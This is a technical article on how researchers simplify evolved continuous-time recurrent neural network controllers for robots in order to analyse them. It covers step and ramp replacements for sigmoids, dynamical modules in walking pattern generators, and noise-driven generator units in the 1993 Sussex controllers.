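# Simplifying Evolved Neural Networks in Order to Analyse Them

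## Evolved neural controllers and the ways of simplifying them

In evolutionary robotics, researchers evolve the neural networks that control robots or simulated agents instead of designing them. An evolutionary algorithm tries out many networks, keeps those that perform a task well, varies them and tries again. The resulting network, called an evolved controller, may do its task almost perfectly without anyone knowing how, because nobody chose its wiring. Researchers who want an explanation usually simplify the network first. They replace its neurons with simpler ones, hold some of its parts or inputs constant, remove parts, or reduce it to a smaller network that still works. Most of the detailed studies of this kind appeared between 1993 and 2007. In all these studies, simplifying changes the network somewhat, so an explanation that is true of the simplified version may be false of the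 original.

### How evolution sets a controller's parameters

The algorithm starts with a population of controllers with random parameters. Each controller drives the robot for a while, and a formula turns the result into a single number, the controller's fitness. Controllers with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. A child combines the parameters of two parents (crossover) or copies one parent, and a few of its values then change at random (mutation). The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

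Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993), in *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, ran populations of 100 controllers for 100 generations in a simulation of a two-wheeled robot at the University of Sussex. The robot started near the wall of a round arena, and its fitness was

$$E = \sum_t \exp(-s\,|r(t)|^2)$$

where r(t) is the line from the centre of the arena to the robot at time t and s sets how steeply the score falls with distance. A robot earned close to one point for every moment at the centre and next to nothing along the wall. The formula contains no term for turning, for collisions or for sight. Yet when the team gave the robot two very simple eyes, controllers evolved that used them to steer almost straight to the centre and then circled there.

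The procedure looks much the same today. In *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution* (2026), the algorithm first evaluates each simulated robot's fitness separately, then pairs parents, crosses or clones them, and mutates the offspring. The new part is the pairing, which can depend on how close two robots are in a shared space.

Husbands and colleagues argued that designing a controller by hand becomes prohibitively difficult as the behaviour grows more sophisticated and the surroundings less predictable. Even a small controller can be too hard to set by hand. The one for the soft robot in *Walk the Robot* (2025) has only 72 weights and biases, but its designers judged that to be more than a person could sensibly choose, so they used an evolutionary algorithm. The general layout of a controller is often guesswork too. *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration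 in the Age of Overparametrization* (2026) reports that there are no clear guidelines for choosing one when the robot's body also evolves.

Evolved controllers therefore come with no blueprint. Selection depends only on the score, so wiring that scores well can survive even if it is roundabout or includes idle parts. The Sussex team, for example, was able to remove several units from one of their controllers before explaining how it steered. Networks trained by other methods pose the same problem. Sussillo and Barak (2012) noted that researchers had been treating trained recurrent networks as black boxes, and proposed analysing them by finding the states at which a network's activity stops changing and approximating its behaviour nearby.

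### The equation of the network

Many evolved controllers are continuous-time recurrent neural networks, or CTRNNs. "Recurrent" means that the connections form loops, so a neuron's activity can come back to it by way of others. One differential equation describes each neuron:

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i$$

Here y_i is the state of neuron i, and dy_i/dt is its rate of change. The weight w_ji is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i; positive weights excite neuron i and negative weights inhibit it. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns a state into an output between 0 and 1. The bias θ_j shifts this curve so that neuron j outputs one half when its state equals −θ_j. I_i is input from outside the network, such as a sensor reading.

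The term −y_i pulls the state back towards zero, while the weighted sum and the input push it towards other values. If the weighted sum and the input stayed constant, the state would settle at their total. The time constant τ_i determines how fast this happens, with the neuron covering about 63% of the distance after a time τ_i. A neuron with a large time constant responds slowly and retains traces of earlier input for longer. In a fully connected network of N neurons, evolution must set N² weights, N biases and N time constants. That makes 35 numbers for five neurons and 224 for fourteen, unless the experimenter forces some of them to be equal.

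The shape of σ matters for nearly every simplification. Its slope is greatest at x = 0, where it is one quarter, and falls quickly on either side. At x = 5 the output is 0.993 and the slope is less than 0.007. A neuron with an input this far from zero is saturated. Small changes in the input hardly affect its output, so an analyst may be tempted to treat the output as constant.

A modeller can choose what a CTRNN neuron represents. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Beer, 2021) lists the average firing rate of a nerve cell, the graded signals of cells that do not fire pulses, and the pooled activity of a population of cells. The paper also cites a mathematical result that CTRNNs with enough neurons can approximate any dynamics. This is discouraging for someone trying to explain a controller, because knowing that it is a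 CTRNN rules out almost nothing about how it works.

The model is still used, with variations. The agents in *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2026) run on a CTRNN that sums the inputs before applying its activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, which ranges from −1 to 1. Some evolved controllers fall outside this family. The Sussex neurons of 1993 have straight-line response functions, contain random noise and have a separate channel through which one neuron can veto another.

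### A child on a swing

The vocabulary for what such networks do comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change according to fixed rules. A model of a child on a swing, which Thorniley and Husbands published in 2013, is enough to introduce it. Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, took it up again and worked out its behaviour in detail. The child is a weight at the end of a rigid rod and can shift that weight along the rod. Five quantities describe the whole: the angle of the swing, its angular speed, the child's extension along the rod, the speed v of that extension, and the state u of a one-neuron "nervous system". The neuron obeys

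$$\frac{du}{dt} = \phi\,(A \tanh(\rho v) - u)$$

where A is the strength of the sensory signal and φ and ρ are constants. Its state u in turn acts as a force on the extension.

When A is small, the swing slows down and stops. Hanging at rest is then an attractor, a state to which the system returns after a small disturbance, and the shrinking movements that lead to it are a transient. As A grows past a threshold, rest becomes unstable and the swing settles into a back-and-forth movement of fixed size, so the attractor is now a repeating cycle. At still higher values of A, Pak and colleagues found a second cycle, in which the swing goes right round the top, and beyond it a cascade into chaotic motion. Where two cycles coexist, which one the swing settles into depends on its starting state.

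A phase portrait has an axis for each quantity and shows the attractors, the unstable states and the paths from one state to another for one setting of A. It exists only if the equations stay the same over time. This is true of the swing and child together, but not of the neuron alone, because its input v keeps changing.

If v is held constant, the neuron's equation has a single attractor, A tanh(ρv), for every value of A, so the neuron produces no rhythm by itself. The rhythm arises because the neuron's activity moves the body, the body moves the swing, and the swing changes what the neuron senses next. This is the closed loop in which any controller normally works.

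An instantaneous phase portrait shows how the neuron's state would change if its current input stayed constant. With the model's constants, the neuron gets most of the way to its attractor in a twentieth of a time unit, while one small swing of the rod takes about two time units. The portrait therefore shows fairly well where the neuron's state is at any moment, but it is a poor guide to what the child does.

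Hillel Chiel, a neurobiologist, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that adaptive behaviour comes from the coupled dynamics of brain, body and environment. Training a network in a closed loop with its environment also changes how it learns. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025), networks trained inside the loop improved in three distinct stages, whereas the error of networks trained outside it peaked sharply during training.

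### Five operations

Analysts of evolved controllers have relied on a small set of simplifications, often several of them on the same network.

| Operation | What changes | What becomes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the neuron | A step or a few straight lines take the place of the sigmoid | Solving the equations piece by piece; listing the conditions a neuron can be in |
| Hold neurons constant | The outputs of neurons that barely vary become fixed numbers | Studying the few neurons that still move |
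| Freeze the input | Sensory input stays at one chosen value | Drawing a phase portrait of the network |
| Lesion | A neuron or connection stops acting, for a whole test or part of one | Tying a loss of behaviour to a part |
| Prune | Neurons or connections disappear for good | Tracing how signals flow from sensor to motor |

### Measuring the distortion

Every one of these operations distorts the network to some degree, and there are at least three ways to ask how much.

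The most common way to check a simplified network is to compare its task performance with the original's. Both networks must control the same body in the same surroundings and on the same trials, so that the difference in fitness measures how much performance the simplification lost. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, studied an agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. The same network scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used in its evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. A loss of two or three points after a simplification therefore means little if the two scores come from different trials. Equal scores also do not prove that the simplified network works as the original does, since two networks can produce the same result in different ways.

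A closer comparison covers the networks' dynamics, including the number, type and location of each network's attractors and the paths its state takes. Equally small changes to a network can have very different effects on its dynamics. For example, a single CTRNN neuron with a self-connection of strength 8, a bias of −4 and no input has two attractors, at about 0.17 and 7.83, so it can store one bit of memory. Weakening the connection to 7 moves the upper attractor to about 6.44, but weakening it to 6 removes that attractor, and the neuron can no longer store the bit.

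Comparing attractors can also be too strict. Some networks store a continuously varying quantity in a continuous attractor, an unbroken line of stable states. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), point out that most changes to the equations, however small, destroy such a line. A strict count of attractors would therefore class nearly any simplification of such a network as a failure, even if the stored value drifted too slowly to matter for the task. For this reason, the comparison should include the paths the network's state follows over the time the behaviour takes. Beer's agent, for example, completes its whole task on a transient, before its state reaches an attractor.

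The most demanding test of an explanation is to predict what happens in conditions that played no part in building it, such as an unfamiliar object or a cut at a particular moment. Beer predicted from his account that the agent would wrongly catch some diamonds wider than any it had met during evolution, and it did. A match with the original trials is weaker evidence, because the analyst shaped the account to fit them. When a prediction fails, where it fails can show which feature of the network the simplification removed.

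### On paper or in the running network

The same simplification can be made in the description of a network or in the network itself. An idealization changes only the description. The analyst assumes something known to be false, for example that a neuron is fully on when its output is 0.97, while the agent keeps running on its original network. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) uses idealizations to find out whether small disturbances die away in trained recurrent controllers. It leaves external input out of the equation and treats the remaining curve as straight around each point, although the controllers still receive input when they act.

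An intervention changes the running network. Lesions and pruning are normally interventions, and so is clamping, which forces a neuron's output or a sensory input to a chosen value. Freezing the input is an intervention if the analyst clamps the working agent's sensors, but not if they only set I_i to a constant in the equation.

Interventions and idealizations go wrong in different ways. The effects of an intervention spread through the closed loop. A lesioned agent moves differently and so senses different things, and its intact neurons may enter states they never entered before. Some of the lost performance may come from their response to this unfamiliar input rather than from the missing part itself. An idealization does not change the running agent, so the agent's behaviour does not show when the false assumption begins to matter. The simplified network's task performance can be measured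 only once someone builds it and uses it to control the body.

Published analyses often slip from intervention to idealization. Beer removed one interneuron, a neuron between sensors and motors, from his running agent, and its score for catching circles fell from 95.08% to 88.77%. He judged the loss small enough to leave that neuron out of the rest of his analysis. The removal was an intervention with a measured effect. Leaving the neuron out afterwards was an idealization, because the agent he went on to explain still had it. The loss was not negligible, since the shortfall from a perfect score on circles more than doubled.

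## Replacing smooth neurons with steps and straight lines

The sigmoid makes the CTRNN equation hard to solve. Each neuron's rate of change depends on a curved function of the other neurons' states, and in general no formula gives the network's state at a later time. A computer can simulate individual paths, but these don't explain much, even in large numbers. Analysts can instead replace the sigmoid with a function built from flat and straight pieces, which lets them solve the equations exactly within each piece. How much this distorts the network depends largely on the size of the weights.

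### Steps and ramps

The crudest replacement is a step. Neuron j outputs 0 while y_j + θ_j is below zero and 1 while it is above. As long as no neuron crosses its threshold, every output is a constant, so the weighted sum arriving at neuron i is a constant too. With a constant external input added, call the total c_i. The equation of the neuron shrinks to

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + c_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad y_i(t) = c_i + (y_i(0) - c_i)\,e^{-t/\tau_i}$$

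Each neuron now approaches its own target c_i independently of the others, and crosses its threshold h at time τ_i ln[(c_i − y_i(0))/(c_i − h)]. For example, a neuron with a time constant of 1 that starts at 0 and has a target of 5 crosses a threshold of 2.5 after ln 2, or about 0.69 time units. The first neuron to reach its threshold flips its output. The targets of the neurons it feeds then jump to new values, and the calculation starts again from that point.

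With N neurons there are 2^N combinations of on and off, and each combination corresponds to one region of possible states. To find single-point attractors, the analyst works out the target for each region and checks whether it lies inside that region. If it does, the network will settle there; otherwise, the network must leave the region. Five neurons give 32 regions to check, and fourteen give 16,384.

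A step has no middle, though, and a neuron that is half on has no counterpart in the step network. A three-piece function, or ramp, keeps a graded range between the two flat parts:

$$R(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le -2 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{x}{4} & -2 < x < 2 \\ 1 & x \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

The slope of 1/4 matches the sigmoid's at its steepest point. The ramp is never more than about 0.12 away from the sigmoid, with the largest errors at x = −2 and x = 2, whereas the step is wrong by almost a half near x = 0. The ramp is harder to analyse than the step because neurons on their middle pieces pass small changes to one another, so their equations remain coupled. These equations are still linear, and their solutions are sums of exponentials, some of which may oscillate. There are now 3^N regions, or 243 for five neurons and nearly 4.8 million for fourteen. In practice a network visits few of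 them, and a neuron that stays on a flat piece throughout the task contributes only a constant, which is the idea behind splitting a network into dynamical modules.

### One neuron that excites itself

A single neuron is enough to show what these replacements get right and wrong. Give it a connection of strength w to itself, no external input, and a bias of −w/2, which puts the threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values its state can settle at:

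$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + w\,\sigma\!\left(y - \tfrac{w}{2}\right)$$

The state y = w/2, with an output of one half, is always an equilibrium. Close to it the sigmoid is nearly a straight line of slope 1/4, so a small displacement d from it changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dd}{dt} = -\left(1 - \tfrac{w}{4}\right) d$$

The displacement dies away if w is less than 4 and grows if w is more than 4. So as w rises past 4, the neuron goes from one stable state to two, one on each side of the middle, and can then store a bit.

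| Self-connection w | Stable outputs with a step | Stable outputs with a ramp of slope 1/4 | Stable outputs with the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.37 and 0.63 |
| 5 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.14 and 0.86 |
| 20 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.00005 and 0.99995 |

At w = 3 the step version has targets at 0 and 3 with its threshold at 1.5 between them, so both targets are stable. The sigmoid neuron has only one stable state, so replacing it with a step adds a permanent memory that the original lacked. A displacement of the sigmoid neuron fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − 3/4), or 4τ, so the neuron holds a trace of its past four times longer than it would without the self-connection. In an agent whose task is over quickly, this slowly fading trace and a permanent bit could produce much the same behaviour, but in a longer trial the behaviour would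 differ.

At w = 5 the sigmoid and step versions both have two stable states, but the sigmoid's upper output is about 0.86, so downstream neurons receive 14% less than they would from the step version. By w = 20 the two versions nearly coincide. The ramp, like the sigmoid, goes from one stable state to two at exactly w = 4. Its stable outputs jump immediately to 0 and 1, while the sigmoid's move apart gradually, so just above w = 4 the ramp gives the correct number of states but badly wrong output values.

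The table also makes the step look more accurate than it is, because the bias sits exactly in the middle. An external input has the same effect as a change of bias, and neurons in a working agent receive input all the time. At w = 5, the sigmoid neuron keeps its two states only while the input stays within about 0.16 of zero, whereas the ramp version keeps them up to 0.5 either way and the step version up to 2.5. A steady sensory signal of 0.2 would therefore erase the bit stored in the evolved neuron but not the one in the step version. At w = 20, the limits are about 6.1 for the sigmoid, 8 for the ramp and 10 for the step. So even when the stable states look identical, they are harder to dislodge in the step network than in the evolved one, and an analyst can't use the step network to find out which stimulus resets a memory.

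### When steep sigmoids behave like steps

Since the 1970s, mathematicians have studied how steps relate to sigmoids, mostly in networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Their theorems concern steep sigmoids. A CTRNN's sigmoid has a fixed shape, but dividing the self-exciting neuron's state by w turns its response into a curve of slope w/4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A large weight therefore makes this curve steep, while a weight of 3 leaves it shallow.

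The most complete result on equilibria is in *Equilibria and Their Stability in Networks with Steep Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Duncan, Gedeon and colleagues, 2021). The paper proves that, once the sigmoids are steep enough, each equilibrium of the smooth network corresponds to exactly one location that can be worked out from the step network alone. This includes unstable equilibria, which is less obvious because they end up at the thresholds, where the step equations are undefined. An equilibrium away from every threshold is always stable because the neurons are saturated there, so each returns to its target.

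The stability of an equilibrium that sits on thresholds depends on the feedback loops that pass through it. If the connections in a loop reinforce a change as it travels around, the equilibrium is unstable when the sigmoids are steep. Duncan and colleagues also find that the equilibrium loses stability exactly where the product of the slopes around the loop equals the product of the rates at which the variables decay. For the self-exciting neuron, this condition is w/4 = 1, which gives the same change at w = 4 as before. For two neurons that excite each other through weights a and b, with biases centred in the same way, the condition is ab = 16.

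In a loop that opposes the original change, replacing sigmoids with steps can create a rhythm that the sigmoid network lacks, much as it can create a memory. For example, three neurons might form a ring with equal time constants, centred biases and connections of equal strength w, one of which is inhibitory. The step version of this ring has a stable cycle at any w. In the sigmoid version, the condition given by Duncan and colleagues becomes (w/4)³ > 8, so the resting state is stable until w reaches 8. At w = 6 the step network oscillates for ever, while the sigmoid network returns to its resting state if it starts nearby.

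Cycles are harder to prove things about than equilibria, and here the step network has a real advantage. Edwards (2000), in *Analysis of continuous-time switching networks*, developed a method for finding them that Beer went on to cite in his 2006 study of the parameter space of CTRNNs. Edwards (2001), in *Chaos in Neural and Gene Networks with Hard Switching*, restates the main results. If all time constants are equal, the network's state moves in a straight line between thresholds and turns a corner at each crossing. A path that comes back to the boundary it started from has then undergone a transformation of the form

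$$M(x) = \frac{A x}{1 + \langle \varphi, x\rangle}$$

where x is the state on the boundary, A is a matrix, φ is a fixed vector and the angle brackets stand for the sum of products of their entries. The division only moves the state nearer to or further from the point where all the thresholds meet, so A alone determines the direction. The analyst looks for a direction that A leaves unchanged (an eigenvector) and the factor by which A stretches it (the eigenvalue). The network has a stable cycle through that sequence of regions if the largest eigenvalue is a real number greater than 1 and its eigenvector lies among the states that actually follow the sequence.

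Step networks can behave in complicated ways even though their equations can be solved piece by piece. Edwards mentions networks of only four step neurons with stable cycles of up to 252 switchings, and proves that some four-neuron step networks have attractors that never repeat.

It is less settled how much of this carries over to sigmoids. Edwards wrote that there was good evidence, and some analytic results, that networks with steep enough sigmoids behave in qualitatively the same way. Twenty years later, Duncan and colleagues cited a proof of the stable cycle for step loops of more than two variables, but only suspected that the cycle persists with steep sigmoids. There are proofs for particular classes of network. Edwards and Ironi (2014), in *Periodic solutions of gene networks with steep sigmoidal regulatory functions*, provide a method for showing that a given network does or does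 not have a periodic solution. Poignard, Chaves and Gouzé, in *A Stability Result for Periodic Solutions of Nonmonotonic Smooth Negative Feedback Systems*, treat smooth feedback loops whose response functions are constant outside a small window, and prove that there is a unique stable cycle under symmetry assumptions. Unequal time constants, which evolution nearly always produces, are hard to analyse even with steps. According to *Periodic orbits in general Glass networks* (2023), it is still unknown whether a repeating sequence of regions can contain more than one periodic orbit when the decay rates are arbitrary.

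The theorem on equilibria guarantees that some degree of steepness suffices but doesn't specify how much, so an analyst can't use it to check whether a particular evolved network is steep enough. For systems of two variables, *Global dynamics for steep nonlinearities in two dimensions* (Gedeon, Harker and colleagues, 2016) gives explicit bounds on how far the smooth functions may depart from steps before the overall layout of the dynamics could change. *Switching, Multiple Time-Scales and Geometric Blow-Up in a Low-Dimensional Gene Regulatory Network* (Jelbart, Kristiansen and Szmolyan, 2025) examines what happens when steep sigmoids are replaced by steps and the fast variables are assumed to have already settled in the same model, two simplifications that analysts of CTRNNs are often tempted to combine.

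A more basic obstacle is that a fully connected CTRNN, with its shared thresholds and self-connections, does not generally meet the theorems' assumptions. Duncan and colleagues, like Edwards and Ironi, assume that a variable acting on several others does so at a different threshold for each. Only one connection then changes near any one threshold, which lets Duncan and colleagues break the network up locally into separate loops. A CTRNN neuron has a single bias, so all its outgoing connections switch together. Edwards's framework allows one threshold per neuron and explicitly includes networks that sum their inputs, but it assumes that no neuron feeds back on itself, except where the path stays clear of the boundaries that self-connections can make impossible to cross. The theorems are good reason to expect a step version to resemble a network with large weights, but they don't guarantee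 it, so the analyst still has to compute the equilibria of both versions and compare them.

### Networks that are piecewise linear from the start

Some recent work avoids the replacement by training networks whose neurons are piecewise linear from the start. These neurons are usually rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. The ramp above is a quarter of the difference between two ReLUs, one shifted to −2 and the other to 2. Researchers fit such a network to recordings of a system and then study the network in place of the system.

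In *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to networks described by differential equations, such as CTRNNs. Their procedure resembles the one for step networks. Within a region, each variable is a sum of exponentials plus a constant. The algorithm finds the first moment when any ReLU unit's state crosses zero, moves the network to that point, and continues with the equations of the next region. Because the variables influence one another between crossings, it has to find the crossing times by numerical search instead of a formula.

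To find equilibria, the team solves one set of linear equations per region and checks whether the solution lies inside that region. If it does, it is a real equilibrium of the network. If not, it is "virtual", and the network never rests there, although its path may head towards it for a while. In the one-neuron ramp at w = 3, the equation for the upper flat piece has the solution y = 3, but that piece only begins at y = 3.5, so the equilibrium is virtual and there is no memory. At w = 5, the solution is y = 5 and the piece begins at 4.5, so the equilibrium is real. For a cycle, the team guesses which regions it passes through, then solves for the crossing points and the time spent in each region. This method finds both stable cycles and unstable ones, which are hard to find by simulation because the network drifts away from them.

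P ReLU units produce 2^P regions, so checking every region soon takes a lot of computation. One way to reduce the work is to use the virtual equilibria to decide where to search next. Another is to use few ReLU units. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) describes "almost-linear" networks, in which only P of the units have a ReLU and the rest are linear. Brändle and colleagues fitted a network with 25 variables and just two ReLU units, and therefore four regions, to a standard model of a spiking nerve cell. The moments when the fitted network changed region matched the spikes well. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) adds an algorithm for finding the sets of states that lead into or away from an unstable equilibrium or cycle. These sets often form the border between states that end up at different attractors, so they help determine how large a disturbance a stored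 memory can survive.

Analysing a network of this kind requires no further approximation, so all the distortion comes from the fit between the network and the original system. That fit can be hard to judge. When Brändle and colleagues fitted a model with six ReLU units to recordings from a cortical nerve cell, the model had both a spiking cycle and a stable resting state. They point out that such bistability is common in cortical neurons, and it may well be real here. But their measures of fit compare the model's activity with the recorded activity, so they would not expose a second attractor that the cell never visited during the recording. The step neuron at w = 3 shows that a simplified model can have a stable state that the original lacks. This is easier to check in an evolved controller, because the original equations are available and the analyst can look for the second attractor in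 them directly.

### The generator unit

Unusually, the evolved neurons in the Sussex controllers of 1993 were already piecewise linear. On each network cycle, a neuron adds up its excitatory inputs, adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, and passes the total through a ramp that rises from 0 at a total of 0 to 1 at a total of 2, with a slope of 0.5. Husbands and colleagues noticed that nearly all their successful networks contained at least one neuron with three or more excitatory feedback loops, whose output rose to 1 and stayed there without outside input. They called it a generator unit. Its behaviour is slightly puzzling, because the noise that starts it off averages zero.

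To explain it, they dropped the two flat parts of the ramp and kept only the sloping line. The output O at cycle t then depends on the previous output and the fresh noise n:

$$O_t = k\,(O_{t-1} + n_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{t} k^{\,t+1-i}\, n_i$$

Three feedback loops, each with a slope of 0.5, give k = 1.5. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly, back to the first cycle, gives the sum on the right. Because k is above 1, the oldest noise has the greatest weight, so a tiny early push grows by half every cycle.

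The team then asked how likely the output is to have reached 1 by cycle 40, the smallest number of network cycles in one movement step of the robot. They treated the sum as a bell curve centred on zero, kept its positive half because the real output can't be negative, and worked out how far along it the value 1 lies. This needs the variance of each term. A single noise sample, spread evenly between −N and N, has a variance of N²/3, and multiplying a random quantity by a factor multiplies its variance by the square of that factor. The variance of term i should therefore be

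$$k^{\,2(t+1-i)}\,\frac{N^2}{3}$$

The paper prints the exponent without the 2, which makes the result look weaker than the linear model implies. With N = 0.1, the printed formula puts the value 1 at about 0.0025 standard deviations from zero, as Husbands and colleagues report. The probability of reaching 1 is then about 0.998, slightly less than the "greater than 0.999" in the text. With the 2 restored, the distance is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ standard deviations and the probability exceeds 0.999999.

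The linear model has other weaknesses that remain after the figure is corrected. Noise enters the neuron once per cycle, after the inputs have been added up, so it should be multiplied by 0.5, not 1.5. This correction delays saturation by about three cycles. The bell curve is also a doubtful choice, since more than half of the total variance comes from the first noise sample, and a sum dominated by a single term need not look normal. Without flat parts, the model also predicts outputs in the millions by cycle 40.

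The neuron still saturates. With the noise entering once, the next output is at worst 1.5 times the present one minus 0.05, so above 0.1 the output rises regardless of the noise. Below that level, the noise may push the output back down to zero, but the floor that the linear model left out helps the generator by preventing the output from becoming negative and growing in the wrong direction. The output stays at zero until the next positive push, which can come in any of dozens of cycles. The ceiling also matters. Husbands and colleagues calculated that k must exceed 1.11 for the output to stay at 1 despite the noise, so three loops are enough, but two, with k = 1, would not be.

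The approximation they chose is a good one for the growth phase it describes, and they brought the ceiling back when they needed it. Leaving out the noise would have been a far worse simplification, though a more natural one, since most methods for finding attractors assume there is no noise. In a noise-free generator, the unit never starts from an output of 0, because its output is 1.5 × 0 = 0 at the next cycle and at every cycle after that.

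In one controller, which appeared after about 20 generations and had only touch sensors, this would have stopped the robot. Once the team had removed the circuit's idle units, they could see that a generator, unit 12, drove the right wheel at full speed. It also drove the left wheel at half speed, through another neuron that halved the signal. The robot therefore moved in a wide circle, and it turned tightly whenever it touched the wall. Without noise, and with unit 12 starting at zero, neither wheel would receive a signal, so a robot that wasn't touching anything would stay still.

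### An oscillator made of noise

By about generation 70, the best controller made the robot alternate between circling and moving straight ahead, which gave it a wider path and a reliably higher score. The left wheel ran at a steady half speed. The robot went straight when the right wheel also ran at half speed and circled when the right wheel switched to full speed.

Unit 12 was no longer a generator in this controller. It received 1.0 from another unit that was a generator, about 0.25 from unit 5 and about 0.1 from unit 6. The slope of 0.5 turned the total of 1.35 into an output of roughly 0.67, and Husbands and colleagues calculated that noise made this output vary between 0.55 and 0.79. The motor changed from half to full speed at 0.67. The unit's average output had evolved to be almost exactly at this boundary, so noise kept pushing it across.

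Without noise, unit 12 would stay at 1.35/2 = 0.675. That is just above the boundary, so the right wheel would always run at full speed and the robot would go back to circling. However, two of the three inputs are only approximate, and a total just 0.01 lower would bring the output down to the boundary. A noise-free analysis might equally well predict that the robot always goes straight, but it could not predict the alternation.

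A step would destroy the same behaviour even with the noise left in. If the step were placed at the middle of the ramp, where the total is 1, unit 12, with its total of 1.35, would output a constant 1. Its own noise of at most 0.1, plus the little that arrives from upstream, couldn't bring the total below the threshold. The effect on the left wheel would be worse. Its half speed depends on a neuron that receives an input of about 1.0 and outputs about 0.5. That input is right at the step's threshold, so noise would make the output jump between 0 and 1. The evolved controller uses the middle of the ramp for both wheels, to hold the left at a steady half speed and to keep the other hovering at a boundary.

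## Holding part of a network constant

An analyst can replace each saturated neuron's output with a constant and keep the sigmoid for the neurons that are switching. Each constant is valid only until its neuron switches, as most neurons in a rhythmic controller eventually do. While the constants are valid, a network of five neurons may reduce to equations for one or two.

An experimenter can also clamp a neuron's output while the agent runs. This is a causal test of whether the agent's behaviour depends on changes in that output.

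### Dynamical modules

Treating some neurons as constant proved especially useful for explaining how evolved circuits produce the rhythm of walking. Biologists call such a circuit a central pattern generator, or CPG. In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999) evolved populations of CPGs with three, four and five neurons. They described these circuits in terms of dynamical modules, a concept they had developed in a companion article using a single evolved circuit.

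A dynamical module is a set of neurons that switch together from one nearly stable state to another while their inputs from neurons outside the set stay almost constant. Because the definition depends on timing, the neurons in a module need not be close together or have especially strong connections to one another.

The gain in simplicity comes from splitting the weighted sum in the CTRNN equation into a moving part and a constant part. If M is the set of neurons that are switching, each neuron i in M obeys

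$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j \in M} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + J_i, \qquad J_i = \sum_{k \notin M} w_{ki}\,o_k + I_i$$

where o_k is the constant output of neuron k outside the module. As long as the external input I_i is steady too, the rest of the network affects neuron i only through the single number J_i.

To find modules, an analyst can record every neuron's output over one walking cycle, mark when each output is changing, and group the neurons whose outputs change at the same time. For each group, the analyst calculates the values of J_i from the outputs of the other neurons, then uses the reduced equations to find the group's stable states. If the full circuit moves between those states while the group's outputs are changing, the group is a module during that part of the cycle.

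Beer, Chiel and Gallagher found that the modules in their circuits had several stable states, and that the rhythm was a closed chain in which each module destabilized the next. When one module switches states, its new outputs change the constants J_i for another. The state the second module was in may then disappear, so it switches too. Its new outputs destabilize a further module, and so on until the first one switches back.

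This limits the wiring. For example, the self-exciting neuron with a self-connection of 20 and a bias of −10 keeps both of its stable states while its constant input J stays within about 6.1 of zero. To take part in a rhythm, the neuron has to switch on and later off again, so J must rise above 6.1 in one phase and fall below −6.1 in another, a change of more than 12. An upstream neuron's output can change by at most 1, so if a single neuron causes the whole change, its connection weight must exceed 12 in magnitude. If two excitatory neurons cause it by switching together, only the sum of their weights has to exceed 12. Circuits with quite different weights can therefore satisfy the same condition.

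For the same reason, some parameter changes should make no difference. Adding 2 to one incoming weight and subtracting 2 from another leaves J unchanged whenever both source neurons are fully on or both are off. But it changes J in any phase when only one is on, so an analyst has to check every phase in which the neuron could switch. In the companion article's circuit, the modules revealed coordinated parameter changes that left the overall dynamics essentially the same.

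### How long a phase lasts

A phase of the rhythm ends when the switching neuron has moved far enough to destabilize the next module. If the neuron has no self-connection, or one that contributes only a constant during the phase, its state moves like that of a step neuron, so the formula for the crossing time also gives the duration of the phase:

$$t = \tau \ln\frac{y_\infty - y_0}{y_\infty - y_{th}}$$

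Here y_0 is the neuron's state when the phase begins, y_∞ is the target set by the constants, and y_th is the state at which the next module becomes unstable. A rise from 0 towards 10 with a threshold of 5 again covers half the distance, so it takes τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ.

The threshold depends on the neuron receiving the output, so it is usually not at the midpoint of the sending neuron's own sigmoid. Suppose a neuron excites the self-exciting neuron above through a weight of 14, and that neuron's other inputs add up to −7. The total reaches the critical 6.1 only when the first neuron's output is about 0.93, which puts its state 2.6 units past its midpoint.

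The formula also predicts the effects of parameter changes. Doubling τ doubles the duration, while raising the target from 10 to 11 shortens it from 0.69τ to 0.61τ. Increasing τ by 14% would cancel the effect of the higher target in this phase, but not necessarily elsewhere in the cycle, because the same time constant also governs how the neuron switches off.

These predictions are only as good as the constants in them, and a small error in a constant can have a large effect. Suppose that y_∞ comes from a single excitatory neuron whose true output is 0.97, and that the analyst rounds it to 1. With a start at 0 and a threshold of 5, the result depends heavily on the weight of the connection:

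| Weight | Duration with the output rounded to 1 | Duration with the true output of 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69τ | 0.72τ |
| 5.2 | 3.26τ | 4.74τ |
| 5.1 | 3.93τ | Never reaches the threshold |

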